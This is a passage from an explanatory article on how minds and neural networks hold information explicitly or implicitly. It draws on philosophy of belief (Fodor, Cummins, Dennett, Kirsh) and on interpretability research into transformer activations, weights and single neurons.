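# Explicit and implicit representation of information inside neural networks

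## Stored and derived beliefs, and where a language model can hold information

A mind or a machine can represent information explicitly or implicitly. Roughly, information is explicit if the system holds it in a form ready for use, and implicit if the system would have to work it out from something else or shows it only in its behavior. Philosophers of mind argued about the contrast from the late 1970s, when many of them held that believing something means having a record of it in the head. Researchers who study language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, now face a similar problem. They can inspect every number inside such a network, and they want to know which of its correct answers it stores and which it computes on the spot.

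The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of someone who has learned that there are eight planets. It seems natural to say that this person also believes that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, and so on without end. If each of these beliefs were a separate entry in memory, the person would need infinitely many entries about planets alone.

The usual solution is to divide beliefs into two kinds. A *stored belief* is information that the person holds as a representation with that content, available as an input to reasoning. A *derived belief* is information that the person has not stored in that form but can compute from what is stored. "There are eight planets" is stored, and "there are fewer than nine" is derived. (The Encyclopedia calls the two kinds explicit and implicit belief, and other authors call them "core" and "tacit".) A person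 can use a stored belief as a premise immediately but has to compute a derived one first. For example, a teacher who has bought nine hooks for a model of the solar system has to derive "fewer than nine" from "eight" before concluding that one hook will be left over.

*Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), reaches much the same conclusion with an example that doesn't rely on counting upwards. Cynthia knows that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in her refrigerator door. She therefore also believes that the kitchen contains no fewer than three inexpensive beers, that roughly four bottles are where she normally keeps them, and many other variations on location, price, brand, number and container. Nine such variables with ten values each give $10^9$, or a billion, beliefs. Storing even one per cent of them would take ten million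 separate records.

All this assumes that each record has one content, as a sentence does. A picture works differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a map of the solar system seems to represent all the facts about the number of planets at once, and that it is hard to say which of them the map stores and which the reader has to derive. Neural networks hold lists of numbers rather than sentences, so we can't assume that each of their records has only one content either.

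### Swift derivability

Nobody would call most of what follows from a person's stored information a belief. Some condition has to count "there are fewer than nine planets" as a belief while excluding a theorem that the person could in principle prove but never will. Under the standard candidate, *swift derivability*, a person implicitly believes something if they can quickly derive it from something they explicitly believe. This condition comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in work from 1978 and 1987 that the Encyclopedia cites.

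The criterion gives sensible results in easy cases. Nearly everyone believes that 104 + 3 = 107, although few people have ever had that sum in mind, consciously or otherwise. Harman uses this example in *Is There Mental Representation?* and observes that people answer immediately, without laborious calculation. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most people have never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, yet they would agree at once that he was not.

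How quickly a person can derive something, however, is a matter of degree. Concluding that there are fewer than nine planets takes no noticeable time. Working out that 112 is not divisible by 3 takes a second or two for someone who knows the rule (add the digits and check whether the sum, here 4, is divisible by 3). Finding that 8,633 is 89 times 97 takes most people some minutes with a pencil, though it requires only arithmetic they already know. There is no clear point along this range where what a person implicitly believes ends and what simply follows from their beliefs begins. The boundary between stored and derived beliefs may still be sharp, since a representation is either there or not.

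In the middle case, Schwitzgebel argues, a person who knows the rule does not believe that 112 is not divisible by 3 before doing the sum. They are only *disposed to believe* it, ready to form the belief when the question comes up. If he is right, the criterion not only has a fuzzy border but also counts as beliefs some things that people can derive swiftly but did not believe beforehand. A worse problem, he adds, arises if a person's stored beliefs include a contradiction, as most people's probably do. In standard logic, anything can be derived from a contradiction in a few steps: one assumes the opposite of the claim to be proved, points to the contradiction, and rejects the assumption. Taken literally, the swift-derivability criterion would then imply that this person believes everything.

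A defender can reply that people do not reason this way, and that "derivable" should mean derivable by steps the person would actually take. That seems reasonable, but it changes the criterion so that a person's implicit beliefs depend on how they reason as well as on what they have stored. Two people with the same stored beliefs could then have different derived ones.

Schwitzgebel also doubts the distinction between stored and derived beliefs. He says no evidence from cognitive science divides Cynthia's beliefs into a few stored ones and many derived ones, and he finds it hard to see how anyone could test for such a division. Response times to questions about "beer" and "Lucky Lager" would also depend on how long it takes to process the words, and activity in brain regions linked to inference could have many causes. This objection is weaker for language models, because an experimenter can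 record a model's whole internal state and change any part of it. But the record is a very long list of numbers, and researchers still have to say what would make some of those numbers a representation that there are eight planets.

### Two other contrasts in the same words

"Implicit" and its relatives also do duty for two distinctions that have little to do with storage.

One distinction is between active and dormant beliefs, which philosophers call *occurrent* and *dispositional* (or standing). In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous. His belief is active on the rare occasions when the thought crosses his mind, and dormant otherwise. A stored belief can be in either state. On the common picture of memory as a warehouse, Harry keeps one representation throughout and occasionally takes it out. Harman insists that whether a belief is explicit and whether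 it is occurrent are separate questions, because a person might have many explicit beliefs that never become conscious. The two distinctions are easily confused because some authors use "dispositional" for what this account calls derived. However, a belief that its owner has not yet derived cannot be active, because there is no stored representation to take out.

The other distinction is between what a person can and cannot put into words or consciously recall. Psychologists usually have this distinction in mind when they write about implicit memory. Under Daniel Schacter's 1987 definition, memory is implicit when earlier experience improves performance on a task that does not require conscious recollection of that experience. Suppose someone memorises word pairs such as bird/truck and stove/desk, and two weeks later remembers hardly any of them. If they relearn the forgotten pairs faster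 than they would learn new ones, they have retained some information about them. This information is probably not a derived belief, because a person who could quickly derive the missing word would have given it when asked. It may well be a stored representation that the person cannot retrieve on request.

Social psychologists also use "implicit" for attitudes (often racist or sexist ones) that conflict with what a person sincerely professes. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the word in this usage describes the test. Researchers ask people what they think in an explicit measure and time their automatic responses in an implicit one. An attitude that only the timing reveals could still be stored in memory as an ordinary belief.

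Some psychologists were unhappy with this drift. Dienes and Perner (1998), in *A theory of implicit and explicit knowledge*, asked why anyone should say "explicit memory" if all they mean is conscious memory. They returned to the everyday sense, in which someone who calls a person a bachelor says explicitly that he is a bachelor and only implicitly that he is male. On their account, a fact is explicit if an internal state has the function of indicating just that fact. They also argued that one part of a fact can be explicit while another is implicit. When an experimenter flashes the word "butter" too briefly for anyone to notice, they suggested, the viewer represents *butter* but does not represent that any word appeared. That would explain why the viewer becomes more likely to mention butter when listing milk products, yet cannot answer "Which word did I just flash?"

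In what follows, "explicit" and "implicit" never mean conscious and unconscious. Nor do they mean what a model can and cannot report about itself.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a network design introduced in 2017. A transformer takes a text cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text.

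Within one run, each token position has its own vector, a list of numbers that is several thousand long in large models. At the start this vector depends on little more than which token stands at that position. It then passes through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen, and each layer adds something to it. For position $t$ and layer $l$,

$$x_t^{(l+1)} = x_t^{(l)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

where $x$ is the running vector, $a$ is the contribution of the layer's attention step, and $m$ is the contribution of a second step that works on each position separately. The running vector is called the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from it and adds to it. Because layers add and do not overwrite, something that layer 5 puts into the stream can still be there for layer 30 to read, unless a layer in between cancels it.

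*Attention* moves information between positions. At each position, an attention step scores the current and all earlier positions for relevance, then adds a weighted mixture of information from their vectors to the stream. In the text "There are eight planets. Are there fewer than nine?", nothing at the token "eight" can depend on "nine", which comes later, but the positions from "nine" onwards can use information from both. An experimenter can therefore check the earlier positions to see whether the network had already computed something before the question arrived.

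The *weights* are the numbers that training fixes. They stay the same from one input to the next and determine what each layer does with the vectors it receives. The *activations*, or internal states, are the numbers the network computes at each layer and position for a particular input. The residual stream consists of activations.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) applies the older distinction between dormant and active beliefs to neural networks. A person's belief that Paris is the capital of France is dormant while they sleep. Chalmers suggests that a neural network would encode a dormant attitude like this in its weights, and an attitude active at a given moment in its activations. While a model works through a soup recipe, what it has learned about Paris stays in the weights and makes no noticeable difference. A question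 about France brings some of that information into the activations.

This section uses "belief" in a minimal sense that leaves open whether machines have minds. In Chalmers's stretched version of the notion, even a thermostat represents a temperature, and a system can have a model of the world whether or not it has a mind.

The mapping is a good first guide to where to look, but it is rough. Text in the prompt complicates it, because a fact stated on the first page of a long document goes into the activations at those positions and may go unused for thousands of tokens. That information is dormant, yet it is not in the weights. The weights raise a harder question, because a layer does not read its own weights the way it reads the residual stream; they determine how it responds to the stream. So "the model has the fact in its weights" could mean that the weights contain a representation of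 the fact that can be retrieved, or only that the network is built to produce the right activation when something prompts it. In the second case, the fact would be *tacit knowledge*, information built into how a system processes things.

The mapping also doesn't line up with the contrast between stored and derived. Suppose a network has "eight planets" in its residual stream around layer 10, layer 15 computes "fewer than nine" from it, and layer 20 uses that result to favour the answer "yes" (the layer numbers are invented). At layer 10, "fewer than nine" is at most derived. By layer 20, it is an activation like any other and can be used as a premise. "Input" and "output" are relative to a stage, since what one layer computes is input to the next. The same is true when a model writes out its reasoning, because each token it produces becomes part of the text it reads on the next run. Anyone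 who asks whether a network has some piece of information explicitly therefore has to specify at which point and for which later computation.

Researchers mainly use probes and interventions to find out where a language model holds information. A *probe* is a small separate model that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a network's activations. If it predicts well on new examples, the activations carry information about that property, whether or not the network uses it. An *intervention* is a change that researchers make to the activations during a run, such as replacing the vector at one position with the vector from a run on a different text. If the network's answer then changes as researchers would expect from the new content, later layers were using the information in those activations.

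Even a successful probe does not settle exactly what a system represents. Chalmers notes that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Detecting the separate concepts does not reveal which proposition the system represents.

Researchers and philosophers have given four main accounts of what makes information explicit. In the oldest, information is explicit when the system holds a representation with that content where its reasoning can use it as a premise. In another, information is explicit to the degree that a simple procedure can extract it from the system's state. A stricter account counts information as explicit only if later stages use it, which means that removing or replacing it changes what they compute in the way one would expect from its content. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) argues that anything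 whose behaviour people can reliably predict by crediting it with beliefs and desires is a believer in the full sense, however it stores what it knows.

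## The view that explicit information is a stored representation

The philosopher Jerry Fodor is the best-known defender of the oldest account. On Fodor's view, someone who believes that the train is late has a representation in the head that means "the train is late". The representation has parts, as a sentence does, and thinking consists of operations on those parts. *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence* (Spitzer, 2016) illustrates the idea with a person who believes that Socrates is short and Socrates is ugly, and concludes that Socrates is short. A rule of logic takes any expression of the form "S and U" and returns "S". The rule depends only on the form of the expression, so a machine can follow it without any information about Socrates, and the conclusion is still true whenever the premise is. If brains work this way, that would explain how a physical object can reason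 sensibly.

Fodor also argued from the success of everyday psychology. People predict one another's behaviour well by asking what others believe and want. The obvious explanation is that beliefs and desires are real brain states that affect one another roughly as people ordinarily suppose. For a long time, he could add that nobody had a serious alternative.

Cases in which a person has two good reasons but uses only one also favour the view. *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) describes Inspector Clouseau, who hears that a butler spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief is enough to suggest that the butler is lying, and we normally assume there is a fact about which one Clouseau reasoned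 from. This is easy to understand if each belief is a separate record, because he can use one without the other.

### The chess program

Dennett raised a difficulty for this view with an example from chess. The designer of one chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But according to Dennett, nothing in the program meant anything like "I should get my queen out early."

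Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agrees that such descriptions are common and useful, and asks what in the system makes them true. He first points out that the answer depends on which representations exist while the program runs, and that the code is a poor guide to these. The code might never mention queens but contain a rule that, in certain circumstances, sets the goal of deploying the highest-rated available piece. If those circumstances often arise in the opening, the running system will often build the goal "deploy the queen". The designer's remark would then be literally true, and Fodor would have nothing to explain. The interesting case is a system that brings its queen out early without ever building such a goal.

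Cummins says that this chess system contains information about early queen deployment but has no belief about it. He says a belief requires at least that a representation with the right content exists in the running system, that the system can use it as a premise, and that the system can revise it in response to evidence. The system's record of where the pieces stand meets the first two requirements, and the third if the system can learn. Whatever causes the system to bring its queen out early meets none of them.

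### Information without a representation

Cummins thinks that a great deal of important information fails these tests. Some of it is in the flow of control, the order in which a program carries out its steps. For example, a program that looks for faults in electrical circuits might check the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. If it is checking the capacitors, the power supply must be fine, and the programmer can rely on that when writing the next lines of code. The program's memory need not contain an entry that means "power supply OK".

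A chess program could bring its queen out too early for a similar reason. Suppose it evaluates moves for its lowest-rated pieces first and moves on to a higher-rated piece only when it finds no acceptable move. The programmer intended this order to hold the queen back. However, the scoring routine rewards aggressive moves, because the programmer was thinking of the middle and end of the game. Few opening moves are aggressive, so the program rejects one after another and soon reaches the queen.

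Information can also depend on the environment. Cummins imagines writing directions from a visitor's house to his own, using only left and right turns and counts of intersections and houses. The directions lead to his door, so in some sense they carry the information about where he lives. But they don't include his address, and the visitor can't deduce it from the directions and the starting point, so it isn't a derived belief either. A visitor who also had directions to Paul's house couldn't tell whether Paul and Cummins live in the same place without following both routes, on the ground or on a map. In the chess version, the program follows a mediocre plan for controlling the centre of the board, and good opponents reply in ways that leave the queen as the only piece able to protect its knights. Cummins remarks that early queen deployment is then really the opponent's goal.

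The most important case for neural networks is a rule that a system *executes* without representing it. Cummins compares two people whose appliance will not start. The novice remembers that unplugged appliances don't start and infers that it would be a good idea to check the plug. The expert just checks the plug, following the rule "if the appliance doesn't start, find out whether it is plugged in". If a computer system had the expert's rule as an entry in its memory, Cummins would say that it knows what to do. He denies that this is the novice's knowledge in another format, because the novice still has to work out what to do, and so is slower and makes different mistakes. If the system had the rule only as an instruction in its program, it would do what the rule prescribes but have no access to the rule.

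Suppose the chess program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". The programmer presumably believed this was good advice. Cummins argues that the chess system has no such belief. It executes the instruction much as a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, stretch". It can't combine the rule with other information to reach a new conclusion, and it can't use lost games as evidence against the rule.

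Cummins answers the possible objection that the rule is represented in the program file on the computer's disk. He says the file is a representation for a different system, the *interpreter*, which is the software that reads and runs the program. An engineer could build the same chess player directly into a circuit, and it would play the same chess without the file. The description "stored representation" is therefore incomplete until one says which system reads it.

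Executed rules still matter, because a fact in memory has no effect until some process acts on it. Cummins thinks cognitive science has paid too much attention to what systems represent and too little to what they execute.

### Dennett's three styles

In a 1982 essay, which Spitzer summarises, Dennett divided representations into explicit, implicit and tacit. An explicit representation is physically present in a system that can interpret and use it. An implicit one follows logically from the explicit ones. A system that explicitly represents "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears" implicitly represents "Eeyore has ears", even if the question has never come up. This condition is much weaker than swift derivability, because it puts no limit on how long the derivation may take.

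Dennett's example of the tacit style is a pocket calculator. It gives "4" for "2 + 2" without looking up that sum or any rule of arithmetic. Engineers designed its circuits so that its outputs conform to the rules. Spitzer says a calculator that looked up each sum in a table would have explicit representations, because it would use the table's entries to produce its answers.

Dennett's categories only partly overlap with Cummins's. None of Cummins's three kinds of information follows from anything the system has stored, so Dennett's implicit representations have no counterpart among them. The calculator, however, is the same sort of case as the chess program with the built-in queen rule. Dennett also allowed for tacit representations that come and go, as when an automatic lift switches from its weekday routine to its weekend one. The fault-finder's information about the power supply seems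 to be one of these.

Spitzer argues that tacit representations are representations, since the calculator's circuits carry information about how to add and have the function of carrying it. Cummins would disagree, because the calculator doesn't read its circuits. The dispute is partly about the word "representation". They agree that the calculator can't use the rules of addition as premises, and the stored-representation view is about premises.

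### Does a network read its weights or execute them?

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, in a passage quoted by Ramsey and colleagues, observes that people usually regard a network's connection weights as encoding its knowledge. He then compares the weights to the program in a conventional computer. These descriptions conflict on Cummins's account, because a system does not know the rules in its program merely by executing them.

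A language model's weights are data for the software that runs the model, which loads them from a file and multiplies them by the activations. But this software runs the network as the interpreter runs the chess program. If a manufacturer etched the weights permanently into a chip, the model would give the same answers without the file. So the file's existence does not settle whether the *network* reads its weights.

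There is a better argument that it does. The step in each layer that works on every position separately contains thousands of small units called *neurons*. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe it, a neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation. The step as a whole therefore contributes

$$m(x) = \sum_i n_i(x)\, v_i$$

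where $x$ is the vector that the step receives, $n_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is that neuron's fixed vector. Training determines both the vectors and the conditions under which each neuron is active. This looks a lot like the calculator with a table. The input matches an entry, the layer copies the content of that entry into the stream, and later layers use it.

Cummins could reply that a neuron may be like the instruction "if the opponent has moved, update the current position" in his chess program. Executing that instruction creates a representation of the board, but the instruction itself is not one. Likewise, the neuron might be an instruction of the form "if the text is about France's capital, write *Paris*". What it writes is a representation that later layers can use. The vector $v_i$ is always there, but the rest of the network can use it only by activating the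 neuron.

The requirement about evidence is also a reason to doubt that the weights represent information explicitly. A prompt reporting that France has moved its capital can change the activations but not the weights. Training changes the weights, and the training text is evidence of a sort, but training adjusts billions of numbers to improve next-token prediction without evaluating claims one by one. Cummins's three conditions therefore fit activations much better than weights, and by his test most of what a model has learned is tacit knowledge.

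An awkward consequence of that conclusion is that a model whose weights only hold instructions would have no belief about Paris between questions and would form one each time the topic came up. For a sleeping person's dormant belief about Paris, Fodor can point to a record in long-term memory. One could accept this as a difference between people and models, or doubt that the line between reading and executing is sharp enough to support it. If facts from the weights routinely entered the stream and combined with other facts in inference, calling them instructions instead of records would make little practical difference. Experimenters can test whether they do. The philosopher David Kirsh would object to the whole approach because he thinks explicitness depends on how easily a system can get at information, not on whether a record exists.

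### The argument that networks have no separate beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues made a more radical argument about *connectionist* models, neural networks that researchers proposed as theories of the mind. They argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of connectionist network, then people have no beliefs at all, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston.

The argument rests on the common-sense view of beliefs. According to Ramsey and colleagues, this view treats beliefs as separate states that have content and cause other beliefs and actions, a property they call *propositional modularity*. Because beliefs are separate on this view, it makes sense to say that Henry woke from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys were in the refrigerator. Older computer models of memory also had this property. In one common design, each remembered proposition was a node with labelled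 links to the relevant concepts, and a programmer could delete one node without changing the others.

To show the contrast, Ramsey and colleagues trained a very small network, Network A, to judge whether sixteen sentences were true. Ten were true, such as "Dogs have fur", and six were false, such as "Fish have legs". They encoded each sentence as a string of sixteen ones and zeros. This input fed four hidden units, which fed one output unit, so the network had 68 connection weights and five other adjustable numbers, called biases. Training stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

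Network A had learned that dogs have fur, in the sense that it gave the right answer. But each answer depended on many weights, and each weight affected the answers to many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues could find no part that represented "Dogs have fur" and nothing else. They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether this information played a role in a given answer. They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the extra fact.

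Network A also gave correct answers for two sentences outside its training set, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales". Ramsey and colleagues report this to show that such networks can generalise. The result also makes it hard to separate stored beliefs from derived ones, because the network processed "Cats have legs" in the same way as its training sentences and did not derive the answer from a stored premise.

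One of the critics' replies was that the separate records might exist but be hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, making the sentence hard to find, but someone who understood the system could still delete it without changing the others. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out a hidden code of this kind in networks, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they thought critics needed to show that such a code was likely.

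Others have proposed that the belief is the pattern of activation. When "Dogs have fur" goes into Network A, the four hidden units take a combination of values unique to that sentence. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last longer than these patterns. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, whereas a network has only one pattern at a time and loses it when the next input arrives. If the critic says instead that the belief is the network's lasting *disposition* to produce the pattern, they reply that dispositions of this kind can't be active or idle independently, because they all depend on the same weights. Nothing in the network would then correspond to Clouseau using his belief about the train and not his belief about the hotel.

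The reply about activation patterns is weaker for a transformer, which has a separate vector at every token position. If a prompt says that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, the model can store the two facts at different positions at the same time, and an experimenter can change one without changing the other. The reply still applies to facts that the model learned in training.

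The toy networks are also weaker evidence than they seem. Network A takes in one sentence and gives one verdict. It never reasons from one sentence to another, so the question about Clouseau could not arise for it, whatever its weights. Comparing it with Network B is a poor test of whether facts are stored separately, because two training runs can produce very different weights even when they teach the same facts. A better test is to look for a change to one trained network's weights that removes one fact and leaves the others intact.

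### Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge

In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies described a middle position between representing a rule and merely behaving as if one followed it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) explains Davies's account and applies it to language models.

Behaviour alone does not determine which rule a network tacitly knows. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might conform equally to the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". Davies's notion of tacit knowledge requires more than conforming to a rule, but less than representing it explicitly. It has three conditions.

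- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs must mean something. For a language model they are words, so Budding takes this condition as met.
- *Causal systematicity*: where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, one internal mechanism must be responsible for all of them. If a network completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, travel to" with "Paris", the same component should be at work both times. A network that had memorised the two completions separately would fail.
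- *Syntactic structure*: the inputs that belong together must share some physical property that sends them to the common mechanism.

The second condition matters most. It also answers a worry that the philosopher W. V. Quine raised about tacit rules, which was how anyone could tell which of several equally accurate rules was guiding a speaker. An experimenter can tell by intervening, because altering a common mechanism should change the answers to every question about the Eiffel Tower, while altering one memorised response should change only that response.

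Davies thought that networks with distributed representations do not meet the third condition. In such a network, the activation pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". If the two patterns share no property, nothing guarantees that the network processes them in the same way, and the argument for a common mechanism fails.

Budding replies that Davies requires too much. She argues that it is enough for a model to put inputs with similar meanings close together in its vector space, because closeness can lead to shared processing just as an identical property would. She attributes this closeness to the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors before the other layers process them.

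Budding could have made a stronger claim about single words. In a transformer, the token "coffee" starts with the same vector in both phrases (apart from any adjustment for its position), and the vectors diverge only as later layers mix in the context. So the input contains the kind of shared property that Davies wanted. Paraphrases are harder, because phrases such as "the Eiffel Tower" and "the iron tower that Gustave Eiffel's company built" share only some tokens, and only later layers could give them similar vectors. Even then, the network might not process them in the same way, since it can respond very differently to two similar vectors. Budding's argument therefore needs direct evidence of a common mechanism.

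Budding cites a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues as preliminary evidence. Meng's team edited a model's weights to change a single fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The change usually carried over to paraphrases and left unrelated facts alone, but not always. Later researchers found that edits at other places in the network worked about as well, which makes it doubtful that the experiment had located the mechanism.

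If Budding is right, language models do more than conform to facts about the world, and Network A is a poor guide to them. But her conclusion does not establish what Fodor and Cummins require, because a common mechanism could be an instruction that the model executes, and Davies's conditions do not require anything that can serve as a premise. Budding sets aside whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in a stronger sense. She notes that states of tacit knowledge typically operate only in particular circumstances, whereas a belief can bear on almost anything.

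She also suggests that a rule could count as explicit, in one sense, if an observer could in principle find it in the network and describe it. Cummins would not accept that, because an engineer can describe the queen rule even though the chess program has no access to it.

### What single neurons carry

Ramsey and colleagues limited their argument to networks that spread information widely over their weights and whose individual hidden units have no natural interpretation. For years, most interpretability researchers thought that large networks met the second condition. One famous neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and instead trained a second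 network, often a *sparse autoencoder*, to break the activations down into units that are easier to interpret.

Several findings from 2026 go against this picture. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's activity can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the units of a sparse autoencoder. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Early work on the image model InceptionV1 found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata finds that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. For language models, he estimates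 that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He calls all this a working hypothesis.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most strongly activated neurons at each token and set the rest to zero. In a model that sends each token through a few chosen blocks of neurons, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in those blocks raised the prediction error by just 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) counted how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to stay within the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number per token grew about twentyfold, so a person trying to follow one prediction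 in a larger model has many more neurons to read.

The most direct evidence about beliefs comes from Anthropic. Earlier work had mostly asked what makes a neuron active. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1, an open eight-billion-parameter model, is active for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

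This is good evidence that many of the concepts in a language model are separable, and it weakens the assumption that hidden units have no natural interpretation. But a concept such as "John" is not a belief, because it is neither true nor false. To represent that John wrote the fourth Gospel, a model has to connect the name with the book and with authorship, and the neuron that adds "John" doesn't represent that connection. The neuron plays the same role in the fact about the password cracker, so an observer can't tell from its activity alone which of the two facts the model is using.

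Whole facts are more spread out. Shone and Dunlap usually had to alter many neurons before a model gave a wrong answer about a fact it had learned. Most of those neurons stood for ideas connected with that fact, so a researcher can still make sense of them. Today's models seem to combine widely spread facts with readable units, a combination that Ramsey and colleagues did not consider in detail. As in the word processor, a record can be scattered and still be separate. A fact spread over dozens of neurons would be separate if some change to the weights removed it without affecting anything else the model had learned. Switching off the "John" neuron would probably not do this, because that neuron contributes to the answers about both the Gospel and the password cracker.

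## The view that explicit information is information that is cheap to extract

The numeral "5" and the phrase "the fifth root of 3125" both refer to the number five. A reader gets the number immediately from the numeral, but has to solve $n^5 = 3125$ to get it from the phrase. Kirsh uses this pair to illustrate his proposal in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990) that explicitness is a matter of degree, which depends on how much computation a given creature must perform to extract the information. The phrase "the seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" also refers to five, but even less explicitly.

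The definition refers to "a given creature" because the same information can be easier for one creature to extract than for another. Someone who has memorised the powers of five can retrieve the seventeenth root without calculation, so for that person the long expression is nearly as explicit as the numeral. Similarly, a wine taster learns with practice to recognise at once flavours that a beginner could pick out only slowly, if at all.

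According to Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, Kirsh started from the reasons written words seem explicit. A word has a definite location, keeps its meaning when moved, means something determinate, and is directly intelligible to people who know the language. Kirsh doubted that mental representations have all these properties, and he gave most weight to direct intelligibility. A sentence can be written down and still lack this property. "Police police police police police" is a grammatical English sentence (it means that the police whom police police also police police), but most readers need a good deal of work to extract its meaning.

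Information ranks highest on Kirsh's scale when a system can read it in *constant time*, which means that the time doesn't grow with the amount of material involved. A computer can fetch an entry from a given memory address equally fast whether the memory is small or large, but searching an unsorted list takes longer as the list grows. A record in such a list could meet Fodor's criterion, because it is there and has the right content, but it would not be fully explicit for Kirsh.

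Hadley (1995), in *The "Explicit-Implicit" Distinction*, objected that requiring constant-time extraction is far too strict, because it would exclude virtually every sentence of natural language. A long sentence takes longer to read than a short one. This objection works against constant time as a requirement for being explicit at all. It is less effective against a scale of explicitness, on which a plain English sentence can rank a little below a numeral and far above a seventeenth root. Hadley also denied that the ordinary use of "explicit" is as confused as Kirsh had claimed.

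### What changes if explicitness is a matter of cost

On this view, a derived belief differs from a stored one only in how much work it takes to access. For someone who has learned that there are eight planets, "fewer than nine" is almost as explicit as "eight". The factors of 8,633 are much less explicit for someone who knows only how to multiply and divide. The swift derivability account uses speed to decide which unstored information counts as belief, and Kirsh uses a similar measure to define explicitness itself.

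On this view, it also matters less whether a network reads its weights or executes them, because a fact such as France's capital is fairly explicit either way if it reaches the activations within a few layers. Steiner notes that knowledge sitting unused in a network's connection weights is explicit for the philosopher Andy Clark, who holds a version of this view, but not for Fodor.

Steiner argues that this view is mistaken because a theory of explicitness should distinguish information a system *could* access at some moment from information it *is* accessing. He also objects that much of the information in early vision is physically present and affects what a person sees, though the rest of the mind can't access it. Such information would seem to be inexplicit on this view. Clark's version makes this problem worse because it also requires the system to be able to use the information in many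 ways.

Both objections are much weaker once one specifies which state holds the information and which system extracts it. Information in early vision can be easy for the next stage of vision to extract but unavailable for speech. Similarly, how much work it would take to extract "Paris" from the activations at layer 10 is a separate question from how much it would take starting from the prompt and the weights.

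Others have tried to combine the two accounts. *Explicitness With Psychological Ground* proposes an intermediate view that treats explicitness as a matter of degree but keeps a structural requirement. Steiner's own proposal is also structural, but less demanding than Fodor's. He requires a distinct physical structure that has the function of carrying the content at that time. Structures that carry different contents can share some parts, but not all of them. A researcher who adopts such a condition has to ask both whether a system can obtain the information easily and whether a particular structure carries it.

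### A test from neuroscience

Measuring explicitness as Kirsh proposes requires a unit for the computation needed to extract information. Neuroscientists who study vision found that the computation a single neuron can do is a natural unit.

DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, describe the problem the visual system has to solve. Each glimpse of the world produces a pattern of activity in about a million cells that carry signals out of the retina. One can treat this pattern as a point in a space with one dimension for each cell's firing rate. If Joe turns his head, the point moves. All the images that Joe's face could produce, in every pose, size and position, form a curved surface in this space, and the images of Sam's face form a second surface.

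The two surfaces don't intersect, so the retina's activity contains enough information to tell Joe from Sam. But they are tangled together like two crumpled sheets of paper, and no flat boundary has all of Joe's surface on one side and all of Sam's on the other. DiCarlo and Cox conclude that recognising objects is usually difficult because the information is badly formatted, not because information is missing. Later brain areas gradually flatten and separate the surfaces until a flat boundary can tell Joe from Sam.

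A flat boundary corresponds to a weighted sum. A reader multiplies each cell's activity by a fixed weight, adds the results, and answers "Joe" if the total exceeds a threshold. A single downstream neuron can do roughly this in one step, because it sums the signals that arrive at its synapses and fires if the sum is large enough.

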